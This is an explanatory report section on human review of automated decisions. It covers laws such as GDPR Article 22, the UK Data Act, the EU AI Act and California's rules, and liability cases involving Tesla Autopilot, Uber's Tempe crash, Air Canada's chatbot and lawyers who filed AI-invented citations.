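| The information is available | The caseworker can open the payslip | Comparisons of real decisions, such as those in Allegheny County |
| She can detect what matters | She notices that the hours vary | Experiments on workload, rare targets, prompts and training |
| She can interpret it correctly | She knows how the rules treat varying hours | Experiments on explanations, with mixed results |
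| She is able to act | She has the authority, skill and willingness to disagree | Experiments on pay and accountability, but little on authority |
| Intervening is feasible | She can change the decision in the time she has | The experiment that made corrections take effort |

Most of this evidence concerns one part of one condition. For example, the annotation experiment varied how much effort it took to correct an answer, but not whether a manager would object. None of these studies varied all five conditions to see which combinations work.

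The framework also covers people who never review individual decisions. Some must look for patterns across thousands of cases, such as repeated mistakes about irregular hours, and change the system, while others must enforce the rules on its use. Gaube and colleagues accept that reviewing decisions as they happen may be impossible for systems of several AI agents.

Researchers applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people were formally in charge of oversight, so each might leave the checking to the other. That is useful to know, but the exercise did not measure whether clearer roles would reduce the number of wrong hiring decisions.

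## What do laws require of the human reviewer?

Laws on automated decisions more often require human involvement than specify what the human must do. In a 2022 survey, Green sorted 41 official documents on human review of government algorithms by their main requirement.

| Central requirement | Laws, passed or proposed | Official guidance | Documents on US risk assessment tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
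| No "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| "Meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

Green found the documents through searches, academic papers and news stories, so the totals are not a complete count. Still, 20 of the 23 laws have the easiest requirement to satisfy. If the law only forbids solely automated decisions, the benefits office could arguably comply by having the caseworker click "approve" on every letter. If the law requires discretion, the office must leave her free to disagree with the software. If it requires meaningful input, she must also understand the software's output and weigh it against the rest of the file.

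### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the best-known rule against solely automated decisions, covers those that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

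Green points out that rules like this, read literally, don't cover decisions with even nominal human involvement, so they may encourage organisations to have someone approve decisions without really reviewing them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

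In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score, as SCHUFA does, can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

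After this ruling, a score can still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The same could be true if a benefits office bought scores from an outside company and refused nearly everyone with a high one, even if a caseworker signed every letter. The scoring would then be unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied.

The ruling has limits. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score, so a company whose customers depart from its scores more often could argue that its case is different. The court set no percentage above which reliance counts as strong. It was also considering a case with three parties. A benefits office that ran its own software would have the information the bank lacked, so the argument about a gap in protection would be weaker.

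Under some of the guidance Green reviewed, a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. That test could penalise careful reviewers when the software is accurate. If the software decides 980 of 1,000 claims correctly, a caseworker who overrides it 100 times, perhaps to prove her independence, will change at least 80 correct decisions.

Breaking Article 22 can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French regulator, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that Uber's system suspended drivers with low customer ratings or flagged for suspected fraud,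 and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. Toby Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its policies include human reviews, so the appeal may test what kind of review is enough.

### Freedom to disagree

American courts have relied more on the judge's discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again, as long as they used their own judgement in sentencing. It also required the score to come with a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without COMPAS.

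Green finds this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one if it may only inform sentences that judges would have chosen anyway. This is a good objection to the ruling as a guide for future judges, but it is less persuasive about Loomis himself, since a score that made no difference to his sentence did not harm him.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal agencies, requires more human involvement when a decision is likely to have a greater impact. For decisions likely to have a "high" or "very high" impact, the 2021 version required specific points for human intervention during the process and a human to make the final decision. This lets an agency use its reviewers where mistakes would do the most harm.

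The drawback is that an agency has to rate the impact before it knows whom a mistake will affect. A week's delay in a payment may inconvenience one claimant but cause another to lose her flat. The requirement that a human make the final decision also concerns authority. It does not specify how much time the caseworker should have or what she should read, so spending four minutes on a score and a summary might satisfy it.

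### What makes human involvement meaningful?

Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome. None of the policies in Green's survey defined the idea precisely, but the documents that used it broadly agreed that the reviewer must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm's advice.

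The United Kingdom has since put the phrase into its main data protection law. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A caseworker who merely clicks to approve a decision therefore does not exempt it from the rules on solely automated decisions. Anyone applying this test must also consider how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone.

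The Act made it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one, but it also made solely automated decisions easier to justify. Emma Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, in effect since 5 February 2026. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

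Parliament left "meaningful" undefined and gave ministers the power to specify what does or does not count. In the meantime, organisations have draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things that a human should do or have:

- Review the decision at a point when the review can affect it.
- Be able to influence the outcome.
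- Have the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- Have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- Take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The human should meet these criteria for every decision, before it takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement. Occasional spot checks do not count either, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human was involved.

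The ICO found that many employers would fail this test. Most of those it contacted about automated recruitment tools thought the tools only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one of its case studies, a manager reads the applications marked green, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red applications as solely automated, even though the manager was trained to review every score and clicks to reject each candidate herself.

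The same hiring process can therefore involve human decisions for the successful candidates and automated decisions for the rest. Applying the law this way is sensible because the people who lose out are the ones who need the protection. The benefits office would face the same question about claims that the software marks as likely fraud.

The ICO's approach also has a drawback. Sending the caseworker only the 100 claims that the software flags as doubtful can produce more correct decisions than sending her all 1,000. But under the UK test, the other 900 decisions would be solely automated. This would still be lawful if the office provided the safeguards, but the office could not claim that a person had made those decisions. To claim that, it would have to go back to having her review all 1,000, which might well lead to more mistakes.

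Organisations cannot always tell in advance whether a decision will be significant. The ICO accepts that similar decisions may seriously affect some people and not others. It advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can separate the two groups. This approach is more cautious than Canada's way of rating impact, but it requires more staff.

The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. It treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Apparently, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

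The ICO published its guidance as a draft in March 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later that year (*AI and recruitment*). The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO has also asked for evidence on AI agents, for which reviewing every decision may be impractical. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO wants the degree of autonomy to be a deliberate choice and describes human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging approach.

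### Two American states

A 2020 Washington State law allows state and local agencies to use facial recognition in certain cases, but only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green counts it among the policies that require the reviewer to have the competence and authority to overrule the system.

California's privacy regulator finalised broader rules in 2025, with compliance due from January 2027. They cover businesses that use technology without human involvement to make significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If no one meets these conditions, the business must notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules apply to businesses, so they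 would not protect a claimant at a public benefits office.

### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK rules apply only when human involvement is missing or too weak. The EU's AI Act also covers systems that only advise a person. Its duties depend mainly on the system's purpose, and the uses it treats as high risk include employment, education, migration and access to essential services. If the benefits software counts as high risk, both its provider and the office have duties even when the caseworker reads every file carefully.

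The provider's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
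- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- stop it safely.

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and automation bias was the right one to name. But the provider only has to help people "remain aware" of it, which may not be enough. Skitka and colleagues found that training helped people catch wrong advice but not problems the system failed to flag. A notice on the caseworker's screen would probably help even less. The provider might help her more by showing the payslip beside the score, which would also help her interpret the output.

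The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

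This list does not include time, although "support" could arguably cover it. The deployer is also free to organise its own resources for oversight, so the benefits office could appoint a well-trained caseworker with full authority and still give her more files than she can read.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If two reviewers each reject half of all wrong matches, a quarter of the wrong matches get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but half get through when the same lookalikes fool both reviewers. If each reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, together they could reject nearly 10%.

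Requiring separate checks should make the two reviewers somewhat more independent, since the second is not supposed to approve the match merely because the first did. However, EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the double check on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Police forces such as the one in the London trials are among the most obvious users of this technology, so the exemption could remove much of the protection.

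None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and, as the National Law Review reports, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include most of the uses mentioned above, from hiring to essential services. The start date for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The benefits software would probably fall under the earlier date, and an AI system for reading mammograms under the later one.

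### Must anyone show that review works?

| Rule | What triggers it | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the organisation must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision made solely by automated means | Intervene when the person asks | That it complies with data protection principles in general |
| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the person asks; to avoid the rules, influence every decision beforehand | A record of the human's involvement, in the ICO's draft guidance |
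| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A high-risk use, even if the system only advises | Understand, override and stop the system | Logs from the system, but no measure of the reviewer |
| Canada's directive (2021 wording) | A federal decision with a high or very high impact | Make the final decision | Nothing in the clause on human intervention |
| Washington State (2020) | A high-impact decision using facial recognition | Overrule the system | No set standard for "meaningful" review |
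| California (2025) | A significant business decision without human involvement | Interpret the output and change the decision | Nothing in the definition of human involvement |

None of these provisions requires anyone to measure the reviewer's catch rate or false override rate. Article 14 comes closest, because it requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but it sets no test of effectiveness. The record that the ICO recommends would show that someone had reviewed a file, which is useful if a claimant complains, but not whether the review had made wrong refusals less likely.

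Lawmakers may have had good reason to avoid numerical tests, since courts often cannot find out whether a decision was right and no single threshold would suit software of every accuracy. But these difficulties do not justify letting an office skip measurement altogether when its decisions can be checked. Green proposes that agencies provide evidence for their method of human oversight before they adopt an algorithm.

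### Why require a person at all?

One argument for a legal right to human involvement concerns dignity and does not depend on people catching many errors. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and philosophical work arguing that justice in the individual case requires human judgement when a decision has ethical and contextual aspects. If claimants are entitled to have a person consider their circumstances, more accurate software does not remove that entitlement.

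The dignity argument supports a demanding rule. A hiring manager who glances at a red score and clicks "reject" has not considered the candidate as a person, so the argument gives no reason to involve her unless she does more.

People also need a way to contest decisions. The man with irregular hours needs someone who will listen to his explanation and can reverse the refusal, but that person need not have reviewed his claim beforehand. A benefits office could automate its first decisions and assign its best caseworkers to appeals, where claimants bring information that the software never had. Green objects that this relies on people who have already been harmed to ask for help, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. The office could reduce this problem by continuing payments during an appeal, but it would still not hear from people who gave up.

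Naming the decision-maker also helps, because the claimant knows whom to ask for reasons and a supervisor or judge can question that person about what she read. If the law let the office answer that the system had decided, nobody would have to explain the decision. But a name on the letter does not ensure that the person had real control over the decision. It also does not determine who must pay for a mistake, which depends partly on product liability law.

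The most serious objection is that such laws can make weak systems acceptable. Green argues that governments and vendors promote an algorithm as better than people, then point to human review when critics find faults. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs decisions about help for jobseekers. When the public raised concerns, the service described it as merely a second opinion that staff had to review. Green argues that officials who do not trust an algorithm to decide by itself should improve it or stop using it.

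Some human reviewers do make a flawed system safer. Allegheny County told the public that its screening tool would have few unintended harmful effects because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Green treats this claim as false reassurance, but the county's hotline workers did compensate for many of the scores that were wrongly low, so the claim was at least partly right. The county could know this only after researchers had checked the workers' decisions.

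## Who is liable when the AI errs and the human does not correct it?

When a reviewer misses an AI system's error, anyone harmed by the error can often claim against the reviewer, her employer and the company that made the system. Suppose an AI tool marks a patient's brain scan as clear, a radiologist agrees, and both miss a bleed that leaves the patient disabled.

He could sue the radiologist for negligence. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), in the United States or Germany he would have to prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. The court would ask what a competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances, including that the AI had found nothing. If most careful radiologists would also have missed the bleed,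 she was not negligent.

If the radiologist was negligent, the hospital usually has to pay as her employer, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This route requires a human reviewer. If the software cleared scans by itself, no radiologist would have been careless with the patient's scan, and he would need another ground for his claim.

The hospital, as deployer, also has its own duty, which it could breach by using an untested tool or by giving radiologists too little time. Having a reviewer helps the hospital show that it took precautions, but not much if it knew that she had forty seconds for each scan.

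The patient could also claim against the maker under product liability law. This liability is often strict, so he must show that a defect in the product caused his injury, but not that anyone was careless. The maker might reply that the tool was safe when a radiologist checked its results, or that the radiologist's decision caused the harm. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020), which covers the UK and Ireland, observed that courts seemed reluctant to hold the developers of medical AI liable.

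The man whose benefits the caseworker wrongly refused, by contrast, would normally appeal to recover the payments, and many countries limit negligence claims against public bodies.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

Courts have found it easiest to hold the human responsible when lawyers file citations that an AI invented. In these cases, the AI only drafts the document, and the lawyer who signs it can check whether the cited cases exist.

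Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which courts found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in December 2025.

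Of the 1,492 American cases, Vaquill counted 587 that involved a lawyer and 885 that involved people representing themselves. Many ended with only a warning, so the total of 2,184 is not the number of lawyers sanctioned. Among the lawyers' cases with a financial penalty, the median penalty was $3,000.

In June 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ordered lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing.

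Using a specialist tool does not remove the duty to check. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI research tool sold to lawyers, and the Sixth Circuit warned that even tools from trusted companies can make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which AI legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Courts seem to expect less of people without legal training. In Charlotin's entries for 23 April to 6 May 2026, as of 8 May, 7 of the 15 lawyers received a financial penalty, but none of the 25 people who represented themselves did. The AI's role was much the same for both groups, so the difference probably reflects what courts think each group should have known.

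### A driver and Tesla share the fault

In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he looked down for his phone. The car went through an intersection at highway speed and hit a parked SUV, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road. He was also speeding and pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

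Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Singleton Schreiber, a law firm that represented the victims, the jury faulted Tesla for allowing Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and for not adequately monitoring drivers' attention.

Before the trial, the judge had considered two tests a jury could use to find a design defect: whether the car was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or whether its risks outweighed its benefits. WSHB, a law firm that wrote about the case from the defence side, explains that the plaintiffs had enough evidence under both tests. One reason was that Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, which might have reduced foreseeable misuse.

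The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's 33% share is about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company therefore owed about $243 million, nearly twice the full compensatory damages, although the jury attributed only a third of the fault to it. McGee had already settled with the victims.

Tesla disputes the amount. It says a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $172 million, according to IEN's *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million in Autopilot Crash*. The plaintiffs say the cap is a multiple of all the compensatory damages. On their reading, it would be $387 million (three times $129 million) and would not reduce the award.

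The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In September 2026, the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

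### The safety driver in Tempe

The driver of a more automated car faced a harsher result. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if it failed. Investigators found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television programme.

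The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its software kept reclassifying her and did not correctly predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving and relied on Vasquez to step in.

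The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing failures by Uber, including inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of its drivers and inadequate measures to keep them from becoming complacent. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

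Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash on undisclosed terms.

The criminal case does not clear Uber of responsibility, because a company can pay a large settlement without a court ever deciding how much it was at fault. But the case left a lopsided public record, with one conviction and no ruling on Uber's decisions.

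### Air Canada's chatbot

Nobody reviewed the chatbot's answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) before the customer saw it. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and then apply for the discount within 90 days. But Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, as stated on a page linked from the chatbot's answer.

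British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, understood Air Canada to argue that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, so it did not make him responsible for checking the chatbot. It reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The decision does not bind other courts.

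### Jurors and the doctor who disagrees

Doctors who use AI have to consider how a court will view their decision if they disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two hypothetical cases in which a radiologist missed something on a scan. In the case involving a brain bleed, about 56% sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

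Some of the extra blame may be justified, since a radiologist warned by the AI has more reason to look again. But the jurors considered only a case in which the AI was right. A radiologist may have dismissed a hundred false alarms before she wrongly dismissed a correct one.

Suppose a doctor thinks 100 of the AI's flags for bleeds are false alarms, and she is right about 95. If she dismisses them all, she misses five bleeds, and jurors may judge her more harshly for each one than if the hospital had no AI. If she orders another scan every time, she may find all five, but 95 patients get a scan they did not need, and few of them are likely to sue. Her safest choice legally is therefore to follow the AI, even when she has good reason to think it is wrong.

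Information about the AI's errors can reduce this pressure. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew how often the AI's "clear" results were wrong.

Whether jurors blame the radiologist can also depend on when she reads the scan. A later experiment with nearly 300 mock jurors also involved a brain bleed that the AI flagged and the radiologist missed. About 75% found the radiologist at fault if she looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. A hospital might therefore ask radiologists to read every scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, for legal protection. But deciding first may also lead them to reject more good advice, which could make them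 less accurate if the AI is very good.

Another set of experiments measured how reasonable a doctor's decision seemed when she chose a dose of chemotherapy that harmed the patient. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) varied whether the AI recommended the standard dose or one five times as high, and whether the doctor followed its advice. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed medical experts strongly influence malpractice cases. The ratings below run from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning the decision seemed more reasonable.

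| Participants | Standard dose, AI recommended it | Standard dose, AI recommended the other | Nonstandard dose, AI recommended it | Nonstandard dose, AI recommended the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | About 6.1 | 5.31 |

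For both doses, every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when she had followed the AI, although two of the eight differences were not statistically significant. Among Americans, following the AI raised the rating by about 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 points in 2023. The effect may be weakening as people become more familiar with AI, but the two samples came from different survey panels.

These results don't show how real juries decide, because the participants read short descriptions and did not hear opposing experts as jurors would at a trial. But fear of liability may affect what doctors do even without a verdict. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) reports a small survey in which 21 of 65 radiologists said they were concerned about being legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI.

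### The EU's new product liability rules

The experiments concern the reviewer's liability, whereas the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to claim against the maker. This revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use online.

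A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts will also consider whether the product can continue to learn after release and how updates affect it. Courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, and experiments show that doctors often follow wrong advice. A patient could cite those experiments against a provider who argues that nobody should expect its scan reader to be safe without a careful radiologist.

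The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose those documents, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

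If the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Once the AI Act's duties on human oversight apply, a provider that ignores them may be easier to sue.

Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom he is responsible, was at fault and contributed to the harm. But it may not reduce the provider's liability because a third party's carelessness also contributed. A patient is not responsible for his radiologist, so her failure to catch the AI's error would not reduce his claim against the provider.

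In a crash like the one in Key Largo, this rule would let the victims recover full compensation from the maker of a defective car, even if the driver was 67% at fault. The maker could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. If the driver had also been injured, the court could reduce his claim. A user's carelessness therefore protects the maker much less against other victims' claims than against the user's own.

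The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) points out this exclusion and contrasts the EU rules with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. The man with irregular hours could not use the directive to recover his benefits, and a job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejected could not use it to claim lost wages.

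The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier in some of these cases to prove that someone's fault in providing or using AI had caused harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In October 2026, EU lawmakers were divided over bringing back AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

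Italy has its own rules, in force since 30 September 2026. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* explains that the rules give people harmed by AI a right to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against insurers. They also make it a crime to omit required human oversight measures for a high-risk system when the omission endangers life or safety.

Member states had to write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some were late. On 4 December, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), and Ireland had not published a draft (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced in October and Spain as at an early stage.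 These delays matter because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

### Do courts divide responsibility by degree of automation?

| Case | What the AI did | What the human had to do | Who answered for it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Supplied material for a filing | Check and sign it | The lawyers | Decided in June 2026 |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Steered and controlled speed | Watch the road | The driver for 67% of the fault, Tesla for 33% | On appeal in November 2026 |
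| Tempe crash | Drove the car | Watch and intervene | The driver in criminal law; Uber settled with the family | Closed |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Answered the customer | No staff review | The airline | Decided in February 2024 |

The lawyers' case and the chatbot case fit a pattern in which the company's share of responsibility rises with the degree of automation from each row to the next, but the two car crashes do not. The driver of the more automated car was convicted, and no court found against the company. The comparison between the crashes is rough because one case was a criminal prosecution and the other a civil claim.

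The degree of automation affects liability indirectly, by changing what each person can reasonably be expected to do. A court can also hold a company liable for how it designed the human's job. If Tesla had restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and monitored drivers more closely, the car would have been just as automated on those roads, but the jury would have had much less reason to blame the company.

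The mock-juror experiments show the same thing from the reviewer's side. In every version that included the AI, it only advised the radiologist, and she made the final decision. Yet jurors were more likely to blame her when the AI had been right and she had been wrong.

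## Is it fair to hold the human in the loop responsible?

It is fair to blame a reviewer for missing an error only if she had a real chance to catch it. The common view of AI as a tool seems consistent with this, since its last premise is that responsibility follows control. But on that view, the reviewer is responsible for whatever she misses, as if reviewing a decision always gave her control over it.

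Suppose two caseworkers in different offices each sign a wrongful refusal for a man with irregular hours. The first has 30 seconds per claim. Her screen shows his name, a score of 87 and the word "refuse", and she cannot open his file. Her target is 110 claims an hour, and a five-minute call to his employer would take as long as ten claims.

Blame requires both control and knowledge. The first caseworker has control, because she can click "approve" instead, but she knows nothing that gives her more reason to do so for this claim than for any other. If the software is right about 98% of claims and she reverses 100 of its decisions at random, she will on average correct 2 errors and introduce 98.

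She does know that she isn't checking anything. If the form says "I have reviewed this claim", she is signing a false statement, and she probably ought to complain to someone. This is a real but smaller fault, and how serious it is depends on what she would risk by complaining. She commits it every time she signs a letter, even if the letter is correct.

The second caseworker has 20 minutes, the payslips, a phone and the authority to overrule the software without asking anyone, but she signs without opening the payslips. She deserves blame because she could easily have found out that the man's shifts vary. If she had read everything and reached a reasonable but wrong conclusion, she would still have to explain the decision. But Porter and colleagues think blame also requires falling short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

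A missed error is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose that half of all reviewers are careful and miss 50% of the software's errors, while the other half are careless and miss 90%. When a reviewer misses an error, the chance that she is careless rises from 50% to only about 64%.

### Who gets the blame after an accident?

The first caseworker risks becoming what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but an operator who takes the blame protects the technology, which still looks faultless.

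One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so it disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without some of the usual automatic protections. One pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the crew did not manage this in the roughly four minutes before the plane hit the water.

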